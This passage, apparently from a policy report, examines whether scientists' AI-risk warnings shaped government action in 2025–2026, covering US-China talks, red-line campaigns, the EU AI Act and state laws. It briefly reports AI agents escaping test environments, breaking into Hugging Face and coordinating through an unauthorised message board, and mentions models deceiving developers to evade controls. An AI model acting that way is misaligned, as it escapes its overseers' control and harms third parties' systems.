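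Reported speech also needs care, because outlets can differ on a key word. Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report that relies on the South Korean agency Yonhap, says that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed "globalist" regulation, while Hindustan Times gives the word as "robust". The first version repeats an objection to international bodies that Washington had made since 2025, whereas the second also covers American law. A coder would have to check the recording to find out which word he used.

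### Five governments at four dates

Each cell gives the level for international cooperation first and for rules at home second. "Autumn" means the position at the end of November.

| Government | Paris summit, February 2025 | Autumn 2025 | India summit, February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
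| China | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| European Union | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| India | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |

Each of these ten rows of positions could have changed three times. Three of the 30 possible changes happened, and one was a move away from regulation. No government reached level 3 on international cooperation. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

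Counting signatures can hide differences between government positions. At the Paris summit, the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the closing statement, which China, India and the EU endorsed. Vice President Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not cover national security enough. A coder who counted only signatures would have put these two quite different positions in the same category.

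Institutes' names mislead in the same way. In June 2025, four months after the UK dropped "safety" from its institute's title, the US Commerce Department did the same, renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither change shows that staff stopped testing models for dangers. According to Brookings, CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to those signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which gave it agreements with more companies than its predecessor had.

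By November 2026 the U.S. center for AI safety had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Whom a testing body answers to affects its position more than its name does, because the White House might prefer some findings to others.

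In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A month earlier, the United States had let the resolution on the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue pass by consensus, which is why the coding rule gives weight to what officials say afterwards. A year after that speech, according to the Center on International Cooperation, he told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Panel published its first report between the two speeches, and the US position on the UN did not change.

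The American code changed from 0 to 1 with the India summit in February 2026, when the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the closing declaration after declining to sign the one in Paris. The India declaration was voluntary and contained no prohibitions, so the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines did not get the bans they had hoped for. At the summit, Kratsios repeated that Washington rejected global governance. The change in code is therefore better explained by the hosts finding wording to which Washington had no objection than by the United States becoming more cooperative.

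In domestic policy, the Trump administration started at level 0. It had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) describes the following year as one of deregulation in the industry's favour. The administration moved to level 1 when it gave CAISI a mandate to make voluntary testing agreements. This change is hard to credit to the 2025 statements, since the institute had already made such agreements under Biden.

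The UK's position changed because its promise to legislate on AI lapsed. The Labour Party entered government in 2024 pledging binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers had introduced no bill by autumn 2025, and the government's AI update of September 2026 did not list one. A coder who still counts a delayed promise as a promise would leave the UK at level 2. Under either coding, the government that commissioned the International AI Safety Report did not become keener on legislation as successive editions came out. This is some evidence against the idea that closeness to an assessment changes a government's position, though it concerns one country, and worries about growth or relations with Washington might have outweighed a real effect.

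The EU stays at level 3 because its AI Act is binding, but its codes do not show that it loosened its rules. In summer 2026 it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, while the transparency rules took effect in August. The same summer in Geneva, its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as recruitment, not the catastrophic risks in the scientists' warnings, so the delay is weak evidence of whether the EU accepts those warnings.

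China had binding rules on generative AI before any of these statements. Its main initiative in the period was a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Brookings, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Participants in a Brookings discussion thought the organization was more about optics than clear commitments. India relied throughout on existing law and voluntary guidelines.

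### What moved Washington in September 2026

The United States is the most promising place to look for influence, because in September 2026 a president who had campaigned against limits on AI agreed to discuss its risks with China. Scientists, company staff and chief executives had all called for action in the weeks before. However, the dates make it less likely that each group influenced the decision than a summary would suggest.

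| Date (2026) | Event | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | White House considers reviewing models before release | Not the July incidents or the July letter, which came later |
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Rivalry with China |
| 22 May | Press reports that executives talked Trump out of an AI order | Company executives |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary access to new models | Company executives, for the voluntary form |
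| July and August | Companies disclose real break-ins by their AI agents | Incidents |
| 21 July | Press reports AI talks planned for September | Rivalry with China |
| 28 July | Employees publish Pacing the Frontier | Scientists and company staff |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace | Company executives |
| 13 and 14 September | Trump rejects a slowdown | Rivalry with China |
| Mid-September | Geoffrey Hinton briefs members of Congress | Scientists |
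| 25 September | US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Incidents for the channel, rivalry for the dialogue |
| 29 September | Trump promises never to "stifle" AI | Rivalry with China |

The US and China agreed to hold government talks on AI before the events that are supposed to have prompted them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed on the talks during Trump's visit to China. By 21 July officials were arranging a September meeting, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Employees of the AI companies published the letter Pacing the Frontier a week later, ten weeks after Xinhua's report. The claims that this letter or the Hugging Face break-in started the dialogue both fail a hoop test, because a cause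 must come before its effect.

The dialogue was not entirely new. The two governments had held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration. By September 2026, Washington's position had shifted from that of autumn 2025 and was roughly back to where it had been in 2024, under a president who had previously shown little interest.

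The incident channel is a better candidate for outside influence, since Xinhua's notice in May mentions only a dialogue. But in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments might want a line for urgent messages about AI incidents after that. The reason, according to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, is that if AI agents got into sensitive systems, neither government could easily assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating a channel in his meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit.

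This evidence is circumstantial, because crisis hotlines are a standard diplomatic device and no official in these accounts cites the Hugging Face attack as the reason. The outcome still fits the incidents much better than the letter. The employees had asked for tools to slow AI development deliberately, and neither the channel nor the dialogue's stated subject, the "risks and benefits" of the technology, includes any. An analyst might start by giving the letter a 20 per cent chance of having contributed. She might then put the chance of an outcome with no measures to slow development at 50 per cent if the letter contributed and 95 per cent if it did not. Her estimate would fall to about 12 per cent. A generous reader could object that any US-Chinese forum on AI risk is a start on the "international effort" the signatories wanted.

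Scientists may have reached officials by reporting on the incidents. As the General Assembly opened, the UN Panel published a brief that described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A diplomat who learned the details from that brief learned about the incident from scientists. Only a dated document or an interview would show whether the brief reached the people who negotiated the channel.

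Company executives had more direct access. The newsletter mtslive reported in *7/28* that OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to meet Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senator Mark Warner in the week of the letter and discuss the Hugging Face incident with them. Bessent later negotiated the incident channel. This sequence is only weak evidence of company influence, but nothing comparable connects Bessent to the letter's signatories or to the scientists who wrote the assessments.

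The 2026 record appears to favor the executives. In early May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government review of models before release, which The Verge called a U-turn. By 22 May technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The order he signed on 2 June lets developers choose whether to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release, and Brookings notes that it expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

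Leading executives, who had been able to weaken an order in May, failed, at least at first, when they asked for more restraint in September. Amodei's essay of 12 September urged the industry to agree on a slower pace and asked Washington for a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could cooperate. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk backed him within hours. Trump dismissed the idea the next day, and *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called its supporters a negative force. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI* reports that he wrote on Monday that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that only China was pleased by what he called a sick conspiracy against AI. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with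 six companies at the end of the month was closer to what he already wanted.

Rivalry with China can explain so much that it is hard to test as an explanation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him the leeway to approve talks. Asia Times (2026) reported the opposite view from Chinese commentators, who said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race. If both confidence in a lead and fear of losing it can lead to talks, no evidence about the race could count against the theory. Trump treated the lead as a reason to do less. On 29 September he said of working with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Rivalry explains his refusals to slow down better than it explains his agreement four days earlier, to which the incidents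 and Bessent may also have contributed.

None of these officials named the scientists as a reason. Trump cited China, economic growth and the size of the American lead. Bessent spoke of managing risk and competing responsibly, and Kratsios spoke of keeping the UN out. House Speaker Mike Johnson criticised the idea that Congress should act. Officials sometimes conceal where an idea came from, but Trump had an obvious political reason to cite respected scientists if he wanted to justify the September agreement, and he did not cite them.

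Congress paid more attention. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, drawing on the Associated Press, reported that Democrats pressed for a stronger response in mid-September while most senior Republicans followed the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for experts to brief his colleagues, and Hinton briefed members that month. These were invitations, so they count as step 1. Many in the audience already favoured regulation, as did the lawmakers who signed the Global Call.

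### October and November 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its stated task was to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps leading the world in the technology, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), though an analyst who saw only the announcement might take it for a safety measure. On 6 November Trump said he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence, Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports.

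Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader phrase that does not mention the military. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

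The understanding is the closest that the two leaders have come to a red line. The Lima statement of 2024 is a more likely origin for it than the Global Call, which campaigners might credit, because the same Chinese leader had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons before the Global Call existed. The United States has also acted in the opposite direction. The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to AI chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports.

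Earlier in November, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have been much closer to the scientists' concerns than a statement about warfare, but his account of the meeting, as reported by AsiaOne, did not mention it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text with a definition of an AI incident, or an agreed method of testing, would be a real change from the November position.

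The midterm elections on 3 November may matter more for American policy. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Their planned bills could include independent safety assessments of advanced AI systems, similar to those requested in several of the scientists' texts. Voters, incidents and the party's older distrust of technology companies would also be possible causes of such bills. The sponsors' memos and first drafts will be worth checking for the same signs of the scientists' influence as the committee briefings on California's SB 53.

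### Grades for the five governments

The grades cover national governments and the EU, so California's law does not raise the American one.

| Government | Highest step reached | Evidence | Causal link to the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3, by order of events only | Talks and an incident channel with China, after a year of rejecting global governance | Not shown; the talks predate the 2026 letter, and incidents explain the channel better |
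| United Kingdom | 1 | Ministerial praise for the International AI Safety Report | Weak, because the government commissioned the report; its promised bill never appeared |
| China | 2, unconfirmed | The report's risk categories in Chinese AI law | Plausible |
| European Union | 1 | A call in Geneva for an independent scientific baseline | None needed; the AI Act came first |
| India | 1 | A minister's foreword to the 2026 report | None shown; the summit it hosted adopted no prohibitions |

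Anonymous participants in the Brookings discussion said that the international safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking risks. They disagreed about whether Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously before it saw evidence of human-level AI. A researcher who reads Chinese could check the scientists' influence by dating the first official use of the three categories together. If it came before the interim report appeared in May 2024, the scientists did not originate the grouping, but a later date would be better evidence of their influence on a national government than anything in the American record.

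## Binding commitments

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached on military AI would be a red line if it bound either government. But they have published no text, so it is unclear what counts as a military decision or how to check whether a machine made one. Political scientists judge how binding a commitment is by much the same criteria, which Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues called obligation, precision and delegation in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000).

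### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is high when a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is high when the rule spells out what they must do or avoid. Delegation is high when they have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, the authority to interpret the rule, settle disputes and sometimes add to it. The three can vary independently, so a treaty can be legally binding but too vague for anyone to break.

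| Level | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard law | High | High | High | The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Binding but vague | High | Low | Low | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI |
| Voluntary but fairly specific | Low | Moderate | Low | The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, November 2026 |
| Political appeal | Low | Low | Low | The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 |

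The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep AI compatible with human rights, but they have wide discretion over how. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the convention as including a moratorium on AI that breaches those rights. The treaty only requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban. An analyst who relied on the post would count a prohibition that the treaty does not contain.

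Governments often deliberately choose weak forms of agreement. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that soft agreements are quicker to negotiate, require states to give up less sovereignty and are easier to revise when the facts are uncertain. All three advantages matter for AI. A voluntary text may therefore be an early step towards law or a way to avoid it, and the two look the same when it is signed.

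### What the Global Call demanded

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched it on 22 September 2025, with the end of 2026 as its deadline. They wanted hard law, and thought a treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

At its launch, the Call had more than 200 prominent signatories and 50 organisations. By mid-2026 it had more than 300 signatories and 90 organisations. The signatories included 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, also signed, so support extended beyond the West. No government signed, however, and former ministers cannot commit their countries, so the growth in signatures is evidence of visibility rather than binding commitment.

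The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that would cross every border, and they point to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons that governments agreed during the Cold War. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines would create no new obligations, since human rights law already restricts practices that are not necessary, proportionate and lawful. If that is right, the law on AI lacks precision and an enforcer. This argument works best for uses such as mass surveillance by a state. It works less well for companies, whose duties depend mostly on national law, and it hardly covers a model that copies itself without permission.

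Prohibiting a model's behaviour raises a harder problem, as the campaign's supporters acknowledge. According to the post on the OECD's site, regulators could define "autonomous self-replication" fairly clearly, but "power-seeking" is hard to distinguish from the ordinary pursuit of a user's goal. Even with a good definition, developers would have to prove that a model will not cross the line, and the post concludes that they probably cannot do so for many current language models. It proposes making developers change their methods. A government that accepted this reasoning would be close to banning today's most advanced systems, which may be one reason states have been more willing to sign texts about testing than about prohibitions.

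### What governments had signed by early December 2026

*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation counted 128 speeches mentioning AI in the main debate, so the UN's higher figure probably includes other meetings. Neither number measures how many leaders wanted a prohibition.

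Sitting leaders came closest to the campaign's subject in an appeal that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at the UN on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, and ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

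That institution resembles the independent body that the red lines campaigners want, but crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, while crossing a red line would break a rule. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause.

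Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. InfoCom's headline mistakenly refers to 22 countries. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch.

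Britain and France joined a different text on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as the original signatories. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for non-sensitive results and better reporting of incidents. Many of the promises are conditional. For example, developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reports.

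The companies that signed in Paris promised to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This comes close to one of the Global Call's example red lines, a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them. However, a developer that breaks the promise faces no penalty, and the promise does not cover copies of a model that others have downloaded. The campaigners trace the principle to guidelines from 2018, so the Paris signatories could have found it without the Global Call.

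The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 leaders and the heads of 11 AI companies backed the text, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. A government that adopted his idea would make a voluntary promise hard for companies to ignore. None of the Paris signatories had done so by early December.

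### A missed deadline and what it proves

With less than a month left, no enforceable agreement existed and no group of states had opened negotiations on one. Governments had also not met the organisers' easier goal of starting talks through a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal has the right kind of signatories for such a statement, but they agreed only to explore the idea of an institution.

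The Global Call's deadline of about 15 months was short, but diplomats have met a similar one. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister invited states to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they signed the treaty 14 months later, in December 1997, though the largest military powers stayed outside it. The campaign against mines had a government willing to host the talks and set the date, a role no government took on for AI red lines.

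The campaign did not get what it asked for by its deadline, but it may still have had influence, and judging that requires looking at who acted and why. The organisers say they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that participants included representatives of the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. The EU, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were original signatories of the September appeal, and the UK, Japan and Canada signed in Paris, so six of the eight signed at least one of the two texts. But governments that send officials to a workshop on AI red lines already care about AI risk and might have signed anyway. Neither Finland nor Norway, whose leaders wrote the appeal, is on the organisers' list.

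The wording is also weak evidence of the campaign's influence. Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Declaration uses the term "red lines". Capability thresholds do appear, but 27 countries and the EU had already agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to identify them. The Paris signatories named the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process and the September appeal among the work they were building on, but not the Global Call, the International AI Safety Report or the UN Panel.

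Støre told Norwegian media that the initiative was a response to concerns voiced by representatives of AI companies, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The appeal refers to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. This is step 2 evidence for scientists' warnings as a whole, and some of the clearest from any group of governments, although it does not single out a statement. The appeal's focus on the speed of development fits Pacing the Frontier and Amodei's essay better than it fits a campaign for prohibitions. The leaders also cited recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems, so incidents are a further cause.

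The UN Panel's influence on the appeal is doubtful. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Panel released its brief on loss of human control on the day the appeal was launched, so the leaders had agreed their text before the brief was public. They could still have read the Panel's July report or seen a draft of the brief.

The Global Call therefore stands at step 1. It may plausibly have helped create a climate in which 32 states would discuss an international institution, but this has not been proven. Its organisers take a more generous view, listing JD Vance among the politicians who have supported binding international guardrails, although he used his 2025 Paris speech to warn against excessive regulation. Stronger evidence would be an official explaining that a workshop led to a proposal, or a 2026 government draft adopting some of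 the six risk areas on which the workshops converged.

### Two UN deadlines

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons show how long a prohibition can take even with wide support. Once activated, these weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Banning their use without meaningful human control is one of the Global Call's examples of a red line, and AI researchers asked for a ban in an open letter in July 2015. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes what governments have done since.

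States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 mainly through a group of government experts under a 1981 convention on conventional weapons. By 2019 the group had agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023, states gave the group three years to draft the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to move towards negotiations.

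In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to back future negotiations. The United States voted against the resolution after supporting the previous year's. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration partly explains the reversal. Under the convention, however, governments decide by consensus, so the majority could not override the six states that voted against.

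At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger terms. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

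The same story describes Guterres's goal for 2026 in one place as launching negotiations and in another as concluding a binding deal. His 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. States met neither goal. The scientists' 2015 letter may still have influenced how diplomats think about human control, but eleven years later no binding obligation can be credited to it.

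Days after the conference, Guterres set another deadline. At the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story, reports that he asked states to "begin discussions" on one. A single meeting would satisfy the second version, so the difference will matter in November 2027.

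This framework would require much less of governments than a weapons ban. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it beforehand as a structure on which countries can build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Governments could agree to that within a year because it would not be binding. Independent oversight is the demanding part because governments would have to delegate authority, and Washington has rejected global governance of AI since 2025.

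Guterres leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend the plan to his successor. The Bridgetown summit did not produce a negotiated agreement either. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes its outcome as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that states should urgently start negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), even though the conference had just postponed them.

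Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her government to buy AI systems only if it has the right to switch them off. Like Macron's idea about access to markets, this would make rules binding without a treaty, since a buyer can write the condition into a contract. A small state has little bargaining power alone, but the 32 states behind the September appeal would have more if they used the same clause.

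### Obligations that became law

The enforceable rules of 2025 and 2026 came from the EU and US states. Their drafting dates matter most for judging whether scientists' statements influenced them.

| Law | Main requirements | Enforcement | First drafted | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | April 2021 for the Act; 2022 and 2023 for these rules | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 |
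| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2025; safety rules added in July | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general and a new oversight office; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | March 2025 | January 2027 |

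The EU's rules are the strongest on all three of Abbott's dimensions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Legislators set that date in the 2024 Act, before any of the statements of 2025 and 2026, so the new powers should not be credited to the letters scientists published in summer 2026.

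Individual scientists influenced how companies comply with EU rules. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The Commission appointed him, which gave him more direct influence on the text than signing a letter could have. The appointment is evidence that governments value his expertise, and it would probably have happened without the Global Call, which came two months after the code.

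SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing programme. Wiener later added safety rules that drew on the report by Newsom's expert group. Developers must tell the state about critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. This requirement closely matches one of the scientists' concerns, but it only gives California information about such behaviour and does not forbid companies to release a model capable of it.

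The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the Act in December, and the final version follows California's SB 53 more closely and omits the ban. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, contained a similar prohibition, but Newsom vetoed it. Both states enacted disclosure rules without these bans, which were the closest their bills came to a red line.

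The post on the OECD's site listed RAISE among state laws with specific prohibitions. That was a fair description of the bill in 2025, but counting the Act as a red line would now be misleading. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers did not yet have to follow its safety rules in early December.

California's further bills of September 2026 came a year after SB 53. Their drafters could have read all the statements of 2025, so timing does not rule out influence on these bills, although it does for the EU's rules. But the drafters, like those of Illinois's SB 315, could also build on SB 53, so a provision that repeats it needs no other explanation. Compulsory outside audits are more revealing to trace, because legislators removed them from SB 53 and the GovAI paper of September 2026 asked for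 auditors inside AI companies. An audit clause that was in a bill before 28 September cannot have come from that paper.

Several of the Global Call's example red lines were already law when its organisers published them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has banned social scoring by AI and some forms of manipulation since February 2025. These bans show that governments can legislate red lines for uses of AI, but they are not evidence that the campaign succeeded.

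### The White House accord

At the federal level, by contrast, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation.

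The accord is somewhat precise and provides for an outside auditor, but it is not legally binding. If the auditor reports a serious fault, the company can carry on without breaking any law. SB 53 covers a narrower set of duties, but a company that fails to publish its safety framework can face a penalty. Of the two, only SB 53 reaches step 4 on the four-step scale, although the president's signature attracted more attention.

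Voluntary commitments can become law later. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 then made publication compulsory for the largest developers. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could likewise write the accord's auditors into law. But companies could also cite the accord as proof that no law is necessary. If lobbyists use it that way against the first audit bill, the accord will have weakened one of the scientists' requests that it appeared to grant.

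GovAI's paper, the most obvious candidate, could not have caused the accord, because GovAI published it one day before the signing, when the companies must already have been discussing the terms. Earlier warnings could have contributed, including those from executives who signed the accord.

### Requests and results

The marks below describe results, regardless of what caused them. "Already under way" means that governments or companies had begun the measure before the request. Guterres's call for a framework is not included because its deadline is in November 2027. No request was marked "met".

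| Request | Who asked | Result by early December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No agreement and no negotiations | Not met |
| A UN resolution or ministerial statement to start negotiations by the end of 2026 | Organisers of the Global Call | 32 states and the European Commission support exploring an institution | Not met |
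| A UN Panel brief on verifiable red lines | Organisers of the Global Call | A brief on loss of human control | Partly met |
| Red lines in the Global Dialogue's official outcomes | Global Partners Digital | No prohibitions in the co-chairs' four areas of convergence | Not met |
| Safety assurances from developers | Shanghai statement, July 2025 | Binding duties in the EU and California, drafted before the statement | Already under way |
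| A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Statement on Superintelligence | No such prohibition | Not met |
| US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | Pacing the Frontier | Talks and an incident channel with China, but no pacing tools | Not met |
| Auditors inside leading AI companies | GovAI's September paper | Outside auditors under a voluntary accord signed a day later | Already under way |
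| Means to shut down high-stakes experiments | GovAI's September paper | Voluntary shutdown promises from the companies that signed in Paris | Partly met |
| A binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026 | António Guterres | Talks extended to 2028 | Not met |

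## Research funding and new institutions

The Singapore Consensus is missing from that list of requests because it proposes no legislation. It asks governments and companies to spend more on AI safety research, so evidence of its influence should be in budgets and calls for research proposals.

Research funding is a stricter test of policy influence than official statements, because a government that pays for research has less to spend on other things. Budgets also give amounts and dates. But governments can make spending look larger or newer than it is by announcing the same sum twice, combining several years into one figure or renaming an old programme.

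### How to test whether money followed

The analyst starts by listing public funding calls on AI safety from the years before and after a statement, dating each call by when the funder announced it, because project start dates can mislead. AI Singapore, the country's national AI research programme, announced a call in June 2024 for projects that would start on 6 January 2025 (AI Singapore, *AI Research Grant Call*, 2024). The first full International AI Safety Report came out later that January, so an analyst using start dates could mistake those projects for a response to it.

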